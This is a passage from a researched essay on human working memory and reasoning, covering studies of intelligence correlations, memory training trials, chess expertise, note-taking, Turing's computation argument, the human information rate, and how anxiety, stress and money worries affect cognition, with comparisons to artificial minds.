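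Some of this correlation probably came from arithmetic. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) points out that people had to work out the values of A and B when A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8 in one of the memory tests, and the average length of someone's working day in one of the reasoning tests. A person who is good at arithmetic will do well on both, whatever their working memory capacity.

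Later estimates were lower and varied more. In *Working Memory and Intelligence* (2005), Ackerman, Beier and Boyle combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.48 across 86 samples. Two replies published the same year gave higher figures. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway put the correlation at 0.72, using 14 data sets on fluid intelligence. Klaus Oberauer and three colleagues reanalysed the data from the original meta-analysis and got 0.85.

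The estimates differ partly because Ackerman's team averaged correlations between single tests, while the replies estimated the correlation between latent factors. A latent factor is a statistical estimate of what several tests of the same ability have in common. Scores on any single test also depend on luck, lapses of attention and skill with its particular material, which lowers the test's correlation with other measures. Early studies that paired one simple task with one intelligence test typically found that the two shared only about 10% of their variance, according to *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*.

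Ackerman's team had already corrected their average for chance errors, such as luck and lapses of attention. That correction doesn't remove the effect of skill with particular material, because someone who is quick with numbers will be quick with them every time. A latent factor excludes most of that effect if its tests use different material. Oberauer's group also argued that flaws in the original meta-analysis's statistical methods made its estimate too low.

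Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences in one score that the other can predict. For a correlation of 0.72, this is 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52, or about half. The table uses each of the three estimates to predict the reasoning score of someone whose working memory is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people. Reasoning scores are on the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

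| Estimate | Correlation | Shared variance | Predicted reasoning score | Typical error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and colleagues | 0.48 | 23% | 107 | 13 points |
| Kane, Hambrick and Conway | 0.72 | 52% | 111 | 10 points |
| Oberauer and three colleagues | 0.85 | 72% | 113 | 8 points |

Even if the highest estimate is correct, many people with good working memories could reason no better than average. The latent estimates probably better describe how working memory and reasoning are related, but real tests are not perfectly reliable, so predictions based on them are less accurate than the table suggests.

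A correlation also doesn't show that working memory causes the differences in reasoning. People who make little effort on one test may do the same on the next, and anxious people may do worse on both. Correlations also can't reveal limits that everyone shares. If nobody could relate more than four variables at once, for example, that limit would not produce any differences between people.

### Working memory and school mathematics

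Longitudinal studies measure working memory years before attainment to help show which came first. In *Cognitive Predictors of Achievement Growth in Mathematics* (2011), the psychologist David Geary tested 177 children at the start of first grade and followed their mathematics scores through fifth grade. Children who did better on tests of the controlling part of working memory later did better in mathematics, even after Geary allowed for differences in intelligence and processing speed.

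Geary measured the children's working memory before most of their five years of mathematics lessons, so the later lessons cannot have raised those scores. Something else, such as help at home, could still have improved both working memory and attainment in mathematics. Children who could place numbers accurately on a line and add by efficient counting early on also did better in later years than their working memory and intelligence would have predicted. Both a larger working memory and early knowledge of mathematics therefore seem to give a child an advantage in the subject.

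### Storage or control of attention

Psychologists disagree about why people with larger working memories reason better. These people may simply store more of the problem, but Randall Engle, Kane and others argue that the advantage lies in controlling attention. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, a review that supports their view, describes this control as the ability to keep a goal in mind, resist interference and discard outdated information.

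Digit span tests provide some evidence for this view. Repeating digits backwards requires no more storage than repeating them forwards, yet Hagemann's team report that scores on the backward test are almost twice as closely tied to general intelligence. They also describe a study in which working memory correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.59. Tests of simple storage did not improve the prediction of fluid intelligence once the researchers had accounted for working memory.

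But easy and hard span tests may not be so different. Unsworth and Engle (2007), in *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*, reviewed studies that used both and concluded that they largely measure the same basic processes. Even repeating a long list of digits in order requires finding the right digit at each step and keeping the others from intruding. If so, comparing easy span tests with hard ones can't separate storage from attention. Cochrane, Simmering and Green (2019), in *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, gave adults and children aged seven to nine many tests of memory and attention, and concluded that both contribute to fluid intelligence.

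Oberauer, Süß and colleagues (2008) argue in *Which Working Memory Functions Predict Intelligence* that working memory supports reasoning because it lets people form temporary links between items, and so see how the items relate. They consider this a better explanation than storage or attention. It fits the later experiments on word lists, in which people remembered the words but lost track of which one went where.

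The explanations have different implications for an artificial mind. Suppose a doctor can keep four facts about a patient in mind and a machine can keep forty. If people with larger working memories reason better because they store more, the machine should have a large advantage. If they reason better because they control their attention, the extra facts will help only if the machine can pick out the ones that matter, and otherwise may get in the way. If they reason better because they link facts together, the machine must also work out which facts explain which, and forty facts form 780 pairs.

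These studies show what makes some people better at reasoning than others, which may not be what limits everyone's reasoning. If everybody had nearly the same amount of storage but very different control of attention, attention would explain almost all of the differences in reasoning, yet more storage might still help everybody. The evidence for attention control therefore weakens the case that more storage alone would make a mind reason better, but doesn't rule it out.

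### Training with the dual n-back task

The ideal test of whether a larger working memory causes better reasoning would enlarge some people's working memories and leave others unchanged. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported an experiment close to this. They trained adults on the dual n-back task, which combines two n-back tasks, one with spoken letters and one with the positions of squares on a screen. The program raised *n* when a person did well and lowered it when they struggled.

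Participants trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while control groups did no training between the two tests. The trained groups improved more on matrix puzzles, which test fluid intelligence using grids with a missing shape, and people who trained for longer gained more. The researchers concluded that training on a memory task could raise fluid intelligence, which many psychologists had thought adults could not change much.

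Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, found several problems with this result. It combined four small studies, some with as few as seven or eight people in a group, and only two found that training helped. The studies also tested people differently. The 8-day groups took one matrix test and everyone else took another, with a limit of 20 minutes for the 19-day groups and 10 minutes for the 12- and 17-day groups.

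People who had only 10 minutes for a reasoning test scored much lower than those who had 20. These tests therefore measure speed as well as the ability to solve the problems, and someone who could solve every puzzle in an hour might score poorly. Many of the correlations between test scores and working memory may also partly reflect how quickly people work, so they are weak evidence that working memory sets a ceiling on the problems people can solve.

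The control groups were another weakness. People who have trained for weeks may try harder on the second test because they expect to do better. Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, asked whether any demanding programme would have produced the same gain. Testing this requires an active control group, which trains just as hard on something that shouldn't improve working memory.

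Redick's team ran such a trial with 73 young adults: 24 practised the dual n-back task, 29 practised a visual search task and 20 had no training. In the search task, people had to spot an F among similar letters and report which way it faced. This task also became harder as people improved. The researchers chose it because earlier studies of more than 500 people had found no link between visual search and working memory capacity. Both training groups completed 20 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, memory and other abilities before, halfway through and after the training.

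Almost everyone in the n-back group improved at the n-back task, and one person reached 10-back. But they didn't improve more than the active control group, or even the untrained group, on any of the 17 tests, so the use of an active control group doesn't explain the lack of an effect. The trial was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized benefit, but it could have missed a small one.

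Many of the trained participants nevertheless felt the practice had helped. Ten of 23 in the n-back group said it had changed how they went about daily activities, compared with 5 of 49 in the other two groups. One wrote, "My ability to multitask has improved", although the multitasking tests showed no benefit.

### Later trials and meta-analyses

In the wider literature, the size of the benefit seemed to depend on the control group. Redick's paper cites an earlier meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, who looked at tests of nonverbal ability. Trained people had an average advantage of 0.38 standard deviations in 12 comparisons with untreated control groups, but no average advantage in 10 comparisons with treated control groups.

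Training produces near transfer when it improves performance on similar tasks, and far transfer when it improves quite different abilities. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, looked for both in 145 comparisons from 87 publications. The table gives their main results for comparisons with active control groups, as summarised by Hagemann and colleagues. The values in the last column are based on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution.

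| Type of test | Advantage of trained people (standard deviations) | Controls whom the average trained person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| The practised task, or one very like it | About 0.8 | 79% |
| Other working memory tests | About 0.3 | 62% |
| Reasoning, reading and arithmetic | Below 0.1 | At most 54% |

An advantage of 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 points on the IQ scale, and the true figure may well be zero.

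Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group matters. Jacky Au and colleagues compared many meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. If they were right, one couldn't dismiss the positive trials just because their control groups did nothing. *Cognitive Training* (2022), a review of the field, attributes their result to statistical mistakes, including treating overlapping meta-analyses as independent. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* (2022) identifies the type of control group as the main reason trials have disagreed.

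*Training Working Memory for Two Years* reports that people's working memory improved but their intelligence did not. In the six-week online trial described in *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017), people aged 18 to 40 scored higher on several reasoning tests after training. Both control groups also improved, which suggests that the gains came from familiarity with the tests.

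Training doesn't seem to help children much more than it helps adults. *The Effectiveness of Working Memory Training for Children*, a review, finds small to moderate gains on tasks similar to the trained ones and minimal evidence of wider benefits, although a few randomized trials have reported improvements in intelligence and schoolwork.

In *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, Rode, Robson and colleagues (2014) compared 156 third-grade children who trained for about 17 half-hour sessions with 126 who had ordinary lessons. The trained children became much better at the training task, but the effects on their schoolwork were very small and inconsistent, even though children who did well on the task also tended to do well at school.

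### Whether training enlarged working memory at all

The training may have only taught people to do the task, without enlarging their working memory. If so, these failures don't count against the idea that a larger working memory causes better reasoning. In Redick's trial, participants described grouping the letters into threes and picturing each letter inside its square, and the person who reached 10-back did both. Sidney Smith's recoding of binary digits worked in much the same way. It fit more into each chunk without adding chunks, and it wouldn't help with a matrix puzzle.

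Other tests of working memory can help distinguish the two. Redick's n-back group improved no more than the others on two span tests, so their capacity probably hadn't changed, and the trial could not show what a larger capacity would do. The six-week online trial has the same problem.

Trials in which people improved on memory tests they hadn't trained on provide better evidence. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people on span tests. They improved on similar tests with different material, but not on tests of fluid intelligence. *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* reports gains in working memory with no improvement in solving analogies. Even in these trials, people may only have learned a way of doing span tests that works with any material.

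The expected benefit is also small. If the average gain of 0.3 standard deviations on other memory tests were a real increase in capacity, and the correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning were entirely causal, reasoning should improve by 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.22 standard deviations, or about three IQ points. A trial that compared two groups only after training would need roughly 300 people in each to detect this reliably, and most trials have had far fewer. The 2016 meta-analysis, which pooled many trials, found an average benefit less than half the predicted size. This is fair evidence that the correlation isn't entirely causal, but a weaker causal effect is still possible.

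Redick's team give another reason why a real gain might not transfer. If working memory and fluid intelligence share half of their variance, the other half of what working memory tests measure is unrelated to fluid intelligence, and training might improve only that half.

Researchers are still trying to establish what training can improve. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combines six meta-analyses to estimate how much memory exercises, mindfulness, physical activity and video games can improve working memory itself. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews how unevenly the effects of training transfer.

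Reducing people's available working memory has clearer effects than trying to increase it. Hagemann's team had 60 people solve matrix puzzles while doing one of four other tasks. Tasks that occupied the controlling part of working memory lowered puzzle scores, and this effect accounted for 15% of the differences in scores between people. When the team repeated the experiment with span tests instead of puzzles, the figure was 40%. The gap suggests that solving the puzzles takes more than working memory.

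The experiment supports the claim that reasoning depends on working memory, but the argument about artificial minds needs evidence that more working memory improves reasoning. A person who can barely keep track of a puzzle will do badly with less working memory, but someone who can already keep track of all of it may gain nothing from having more. The failed trials are not much of a guide to whether engineers could enlarge an artificial mind's working memory, because engineers might be able to do so directly, without training it. But the trials were the best chance of seeing a person reason better with a larger working memory, and they haven't provided a convincing example.

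## Experts, notes and tools: how people get round the limit

People with years of practice in a field can take in far more at a glance than four chunks would seem to allow, and anyone with a pencil can keep a list of any length. Both methods make the limit matter less without giving a person room for more chunks. Expertise takes years of study, and notes take time to write and read. Both clearly work for remembering things, but it is less clear that they can replace relating several things in mind at once.

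### Chess positions, real and scrambled

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared chess masters with weaker players and found a clear difference in memory. After looking at a position for five seconds, a master could put almost every piece back in its place. The two groups did not differ much in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but masters spent their time on good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones.

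Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same pieces scattered at random. The table gives the average number of pieces each player replaced correctly after one five-second look at a board with about 25 pieces.

| Player | Real position | Random position |
|---|---|---|
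| Master | 16 | 2 |
| Club player | 8 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 3 |

The master did no better than the others on random boards, so the advantage on real ones cannot have come from a better general memory. Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. If someone can remember 20 pieces but has room for only about five chunks, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. They suggested that the master keeps in mind just a label for each chunk and recovers the pieces from long-term memory, a few tenths of a second apart. Remembering the particular game made little difference. In a later test, the master recognised four of nine positions and replaced 83% of the pieces in those, compared with 79% in the rest.

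The 1973 study tested only three players, and its finding that skill doesn't help on random boards was not quite right. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments. In all of them except the 1973 study, the strongest players recalled more pieces from random boards than the weakest. If skill made no difference, the strongest players would come out ahead in at least 12 of 13 experiments less than twice in a thousand tries. The advantage is small, however. A gap of 400 rating points, roughly that between a good club player and a master, goes with about one extra piece recalled on a random board and about five on a real one.

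The correction supports the original explanation. Someone who knows enough patterns will find a few of them in a scrambled position by chance, and a computer program that had learned patterns from real games also recalled more of the random boards as its stock of patterns grew. Gobet and Simon's *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* puts a master's stock at about 50,000 chunks. By a common estimate, it takes about 10,000 hours of practice to become a master, so a future master has to learn about five chunks per hour of practice for ten years. This practice helps very little outside chess. When psychologists gave top masters memory tests in the 1920s, the masters did better than other people only when the material involved chess.

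### A student who learned to repeat 80 digits

In a famous study published in 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon followed a student known as S.F., who had an ordinary memory and could at first repeat about seven digits. The researchers read out random digits at one per second, making the next list one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, S.F. could repeat 79 digits.

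S.F. was a keen runner and turned groups of digits, almost always three or four, into running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. As the lists got longer, he started to combine these groups into larger ones, usually three or four at a time. Eighty digits make about 20 running times, which make five to seven larger groups. A limit of about four therefore seems to have applied at every level, and S.F. got round it by adding levels. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell to about six. It fell nearly as far when the digits made no sense as running times.

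*Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* reports that two other people, both with average spans, learned to memorise strings of 80 to 90 digits, so S.F. was not unique. Their teachers had them turn the digits into historical dates or objects and place these along an imagined route.

Chase and Ericsson based a theory of skilled memory on S.F., on an expert in mental calculation, and on a waiter who remembered orders without writing them down. In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch developed it into the theory of long-term working memory. On this theory, experts store new information in long-term memory within seconds and attach it to cues, such as a position in a list or a stage in a story. They then have to keep only the cues in mind. A good waiter, for instance, can use a customer's seat to recall the order.

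Ericsson and Kintsch drew much of their evidence from studies of interruptions. In experiments by Murray Glanzer and colleagues, people stopped between sentences of a text to do an unrelated task. They understood the text as well as people who had read straight through, and took only about a third of a second longer to read the next sentence. If they had been holding the text in working memory, the task should have made them forget much of it. Most adults are expert readers, so they get round the limit of working memory in this way without noticing.

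The theory explains how experts keep a lot of information accessible, but relating that information is a somewhat different task. Graeme Halford, who found that people could interpret interactions among four variables but not five, has pointed out that people can also chunk variables. A driver thinks of speed as one quantity, although it is a relation between distance and time. But while thinking of speed this way, the driver can't also consider how distance and time affect each other. Doing that means taking the chunk apart and holding two variables again. Experts therefore need to know which relations they can safely ignore for the time being, which they usually do in a well-understood field, but nobody yet knows in a new one.

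### Whether capacity still matters to pianists

Ericsson and Charness argue in *Expert Performance* (1994) that people can acquire skills that "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity". If experts could do this completely, a larger working memory would not help them.

In 2010, Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick measured how well 57 pianists, from beginners to experts, could sight-read, meaning play a piece from the score without having practised it. Total hours of practice accounted for nearly half of the differences in performance. Working memory capacity accounted for about another 7%, and the researchers found no sign that it mattered less to those who had practised more.

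So practice mattered much more than capacity, but capacity still had an effect. It may matter more in sight-reading than in most tasks, because the music keeps moving and a pianist who needs an extra second plays a wrong note. The fixed pace of the n-back task turns slowness into mistakes in the same way. After a month of practising the piece, the same pianist could play it from memory and would hardly need to hold anything unfamiliar in mind. The study also had only 57 people, so it could have missed a moderate decline in the effect of capacity among the most practised.

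### Notes and reminders

Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed the research on cognitive offloading, such as writing things down, in 2016. Psychologists had rarely studied it because it counts as cheating in a memory experiment. Risko and Timothy Dunn gave people strings of items to remember and let some of them take notes. People wrote more often when the strings were longer and when their own memories were worse. They also often wrote down strings that they could have remembered perfectly well.

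In Gilbert's online experiments, about 1,200 participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but had to remember to drag a few of them to a different side when their turn came. They could set a reminder by moving one of these circles close to its correct side at the start, and those who did made fewer mistakes. Participants set more reminders when they had more to remember and when they expected an interruption. A note thus gives some protection against distraction as well as forgetting, at least if the person remembers to look at it.

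People rely more on the outside world when it is easy to consult. When Dana Ballard and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of coloured blocks, they often looked at the pattern twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position. They could have remembered several blocks at a time, but it was easier to look again. When Wayne Gray and colleagues later made participants wait a few seconds to see the pattern, the participants began to memorise more of it. People seem to choose whichever takes less time, remembering or looking, so testing someone's working memory without notes will overstate how much they normally depend on it.

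Experts still have an advantage over beginners when everything is in plain view. Chase and Simon also had their three players copy a chess position that stayed beside them, so they could look back at it as often as they liked. The master took an average of 2.8 seconds to look back and place the next piece, the club player 3.2 and the beginner 3.5. Chase and Simon assumed that players take in one chunk per glance. If so, someone who takes in larger chunks will need fewer glances, and a page of notes is more useful to someone who already knows the subject.

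### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some notes are part of a person's mind. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook where he writes everything important. We would say that Inga knew where the museum was before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there.

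On this view, a computer should be compared with a person and everything that person routinely uses. The usual argument about working memory is misleading because it compares the computer with a bare human brain. Doing a step outside the head can even be faster. Clark and Chalmers cite research on the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about a second. Good players therefore turn the shape on the screen to see whether it will fit.

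Otto's notebook, however, stands in for long-term memory. It supplies a fact when he needs one, much as the text in a context window is available to a language model. If Otto had to work out which of six museums to visit, given their opening hours, their distance and the weather, he would have to combine the facts from his notebook in working memory, as anyone else would. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto's beliefs, it doesn't follow that a notebook enlarges working memory capacity.

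### Any computation, given enough paper

There is a more general argument that human thought has no ceiling, and it starts from Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Turing wanted to define exactly what a person can work out by following rules, and built human limits into the definition. The argument goes like this:

1. A person calculating on paper can take in only a few symbols at a glance and can be in only a finite number of distinct states of mind. Nobody can see at a glance whether two long rows of nines are equally long, but anyone can find out by ticking off the digits in pairs.
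2. The person can make up for this by working in small steps and writing down where they have got to. Turing imagined someone who does one step at a sitting and leaves a note saying how to continue. Such a person need remember nothing between steps.
3. A very simple machine can do the same work. It reads one symbol at a time, and a fixed table tells it what to write, where to move and which state to enter next. Turing proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if it has a description of it.
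4. A person can follow the universal machine's table by hand. Given unlimited paper and time, that person can carry out any computation that any computer can.
5. An artificial mind running on a computer is carrying out a computation. A person could therefore, in principle, arrive at every result that it does.

The physicist David Deutsch holds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood, and that a machine could therefore exceed them only in speed and amount of memory. People can acquire more of both by building computers.

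The first five steps are logically hard to fault, but something possible in principle may take far too long in practice. A fairly small language model with ten billion adjustable numbers needs about 20 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word piece. A person doing one of these every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years. By the strict definition this is still a hindrance and not a ceiling, since someone with enough time could finish. But the distinction makes no practical difference to anyone with a human lifespan unless they are allowed to use a computer.

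People can also carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk who worked through a model's arithmetic might produce a page of excellent Hungarian without learning a word of the language. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980, using a man who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, and that a brain without enough memory for it could be given more. That may be so, but adding memory would change the brain, whereas the paper in Turing's argument doesn't change the person who writes on it. Turing's argument therefore rules out a limit on what people can calculate, but leaves open whether there is a limit on what they can understand.

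### Grace's objection to Bostrom

In *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the third chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for an online reading group, Katja Grace doubted his claim that machines will clearly have better working memories. Grace argued that if working memory is like a sheet of paper to write on, people more or less have that already, though it could be better integrated with the rest of their thinking. If it is something more complicated, in which the mind actively juggles ideas, Grace saw no special reason to expect machines to be much better at it. Better hardware would not obviously help, because nobody is sure why human working memory is so small.

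The first half of the objection is only partly convincing, because writing is slow and people still have to work out how the items on paper relate to one another. A fast typist at 120 words a minute needs about 14 hours to type out a novel of 100,000 words, while a computer can copy it in a fraction of a second. Suppose a researcher has written down 100 facts and suspects that four of them together explain a puzzle, but doesn't know which four. There are almost four million ways to choose four facts from 100, and checking them all at five seconds each would take more than seven months without a break. A mind that could hold all 100 facts and notice the right four would save nearly all of that time.

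Real researchers don't search like this. They have a hunch about which facts matter and never consider most combinations. A machine would need good hunches too, because the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts and would soon exceed what any realistic memory could hold. The reply to Grace shows that a notebook isn't equivalent to a larger working memory, but it doesn't settle the second half of the objection, about whether a machine would be better at handling many facts at once.

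Grace's summary also bears on the argument from Turing, because it distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building another kind of mind. Different kinds of superintelligence might be good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach would be the same. By that standard, people who build a machine that understands more than they do have extended their own reach, although they would have to trust it on much that they couldn't check themselves.

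### Ten bits a second

Working on paper would hold thought back less if thought itself were slow. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that it is very slow, estimating that people process about 10 bits of information per second, whatever they are doing. They get this figure by counting how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring any variation that makes no difference to the task.

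A fast typist produces two words, or ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when asked to type random letters. To check that finger speed was not the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, which gives a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Some of their other figures are higher.

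| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking | 39 |

The chess research gives a similar result. Picking one chunk out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely. Chase and Simon thought recognising a chunk and storing its label takes about two seconds, which works out to about 8 bits per second.

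Zheng and Meister contrast this with the senses. The light-sensitive cells for colour in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. Elon Musk's company Neuralink develops brain implants, partly in the hope that people could communicate with AI faster than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still manage only about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work as well. If they are right, writing is slow mainly because thinking is slow, and linking notes more closely to the brain would help people little. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted by Scientific American, agrees that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit, which neural engineering may be unable to overcome.

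The figure depends on what one counts. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds and about 13 if one counts words. The table's highest values are around ten times its lowest, so "about 10" is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is precise enough to compare with a billion, but not to decide whether an implant could make someone three times faster.

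Critics also object that the estimate omits most of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight". Jiang (2026) makes the same distinction in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, noting that the measure counts a Rubik's cube solver's decision to turn a particular face but not the control of fingers and grip needed to turn it. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head. The speed of any such stream is still unknown.

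The more serious problem for the argument about artificial minds is that the rate measures how much people take in or put out, and is a poor measure of the value of the thinking in between. A chess player who thinks for three minutes and chooses one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.03 per second. A mathematician who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true produces one bit. These low rates don't mean that either was thinking more slowly than a typist. A machine with a thousand times the human rate would read and write a thousand times faster, as computers long have, but that speed alone would not enable it to choose a good move.

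Examining many lines of play at once would help the chess player, but even grandmasters examine them one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that it is a deep mystery why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel. A thousand people can think in parallel if the problem divides into parts they can work on separately, but they then have to share their findings by talking and writing, at something like 10 bits per second each.

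## Emotion and reasoning: experiments and patients with brain injury

Anxious people score slightly lower than calmer people on tests of working memory, and stress and money worries sometimes lower scores too. Most of these effects are small, and anxious people can often make up for them by taking longer. But emotion also seems to help with some decisions. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion can have normal intelligence and still run their lives badly. In one experiment, though, such patients invested more profitably than healthy people because losses did not deter them.

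### Anxiety, stress and memory tests

Most of the evidence on anxiety comes from comparing more anxious people with less anxious people. *Anxiety and Working Memory* (Moran, 2016) combined 177 samples totaling 22,061 people. Some had a diagnosed anxiety disorder, and others had filled in a questionnaire about their anxiety. Moran included only tests that used neutral material under ordinary conditions, so the results describe how anxious people usually perform rather than the effects of a sudden fright.

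With 20 extreme results removed, the anxious groups scored 0.31 standard deviations lower on average. The average anxious person would outscore about 38% of the calmer group, compared with 50% if the groups scored the same. The gap was 0.37 in the clinical samples and 0.25 in the others. Even if the whole gap is a real loss of capacity, anxiety would lower reasoning by only about three IQ points, by the same calculation as for the gains from memory training. Difficulty controlling attention might also cause anxiety, by making it harder to stop worrying.

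*A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* covers 58 studies with 8,292 people and reports a larger gap of 0.58 standard deviations. Anxious people were less efficient, meaning they needed more time or effort, but they were not less effective at getting the right result. They had trouble ignoring distractions and switching between tasks, more so when the task was demanding, but not updating what they held in memory. On this evidence, anxiety is a hindrance that people can overcome by working longer.

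Comparisons of this kind can't show cause and effect, but researchers can also put people under stress on purpose, for instance by having them give a speech to unfriendly strangers. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of such experiments and found that stress impaired working memory and the ability to switch between rules. The effect may depend heavily on timing. In an earlier meta-analysis cited in that paper, doses of cortisol, a hormone released under stress, impaired working memory during the first hour and slightly improved it after that. Two experiments published together found that stress impaired working memory in women but tended to improve it in men, although an earlier study with the same lead author had found an impairment in men.

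According to the most widely held theory, stress redirects limited mental resources to whatever is causing it. This would help someone escape a burning building but hinder someone trying to finish an exam.

### Arithmetic under pressure

If anxiety takes up working memory, it should do the most harm to calculations that need a lot of working memory. In 2001 Mark Ashcraft and Elizabeth Kirk had students add numbers, sometimes carrying a digit, while remembering either two or six random letters. When students had to carry and remember six letters, those with high mathematics anxiety got about 40% of the sums wrong, compared with about 20% for those with low anxiety. The groups differed much less in the easier conditions. Weaker arithmetic could explain part of the anxious students' difficulty. They often avoid mathematics courses, and someone who has to think harder about each sum has less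 capacity left for the letters.

Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2005) avoided this problem by testing the same students with and without pressure. The students judged whether statements such as 51 ≡ 19 (mod 4) were true. They had to subtract 19 from 51 to get 32, then check that 4 divides 32, which makes the statement true. After a round without pressure, the researchers told the students that they could win money by improving, that a partner who had already improved was depending on them, and that teachers would watch them on video.

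On the hardest problems, students with high working memory capacity outperformed the others until they were put under pressure, when they lost their advantage. Students with low capacity did about as well as before. Beilock and Carr concluded that pressure took away the capacity the stronger students had relied on. Beilock's later work suggests that students with low capacity more often use shortcuts, which pressure disrupts less because they need little working memory.

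This kind of pressure therefore most harms the people best equipped for difficult reasoning. But the students had to work in their heads while someone filmed them, and few discoveries require those conditions. A mathematician who panics over a proof can write the proof down and return to it the next day.

### Money worries

Anandi Mani and three colleagues reported in 2013 that worrying about money lowers poor people's reasoning scores. They asked shoppers in a New Jersey mall how they would pay for a car repair, then gave them matrix puzzles. When the repair cost $150, richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well. When it cost $1,500, only the poorer shoppers did worse. The team also tested 464 sugar-cane farmers in India, who are short of money before the harvest and better off after it. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 afterwards.

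Mani's team attributed these results to distraction, as Dang, Xiao and Dewitte (2015) explain in a commentary. On their account, people preoccupied with urgent bills have too little working memory left to think fully about anything else.

Later evidence is mixed. Jelte Wicherts and Annemarie Zand Scholten reanalysed the laboratory data using each person's actual income instead of dividing people into rich and poor, and no longer found the effect. In 2016 Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang randomly assigned low-income Americans to take cognitive tests shortly before or shortly after payday. Those tested before payday had less money but did no worse. A 2018 project that repeated 21 social-science experiments also did not reproduce a related laboratory result on scarcity by two members of Mani's team. But *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* cites research in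 which Brazilian farmers whose incomes had fallen did worse on tests of attention and impulse control.

A more recent experiment, *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, found the effect in one part of rural China but not in another. In Yunnan province, people prompted to think about an urgent expense that would be hard to meet solved 54.6% of 12 matrix puzzles. Those who thought about an easier expense solved 61.5%, a difference of less than one puzzle. In Shaanxi province, people who thought about the harder expense did slightly better, solving 60.2% compared with 58.4%. If money worries take up working memory, they should do most harm to the poorest and to people who have waited longest for their pay. The researchers found neither pattern in either province.

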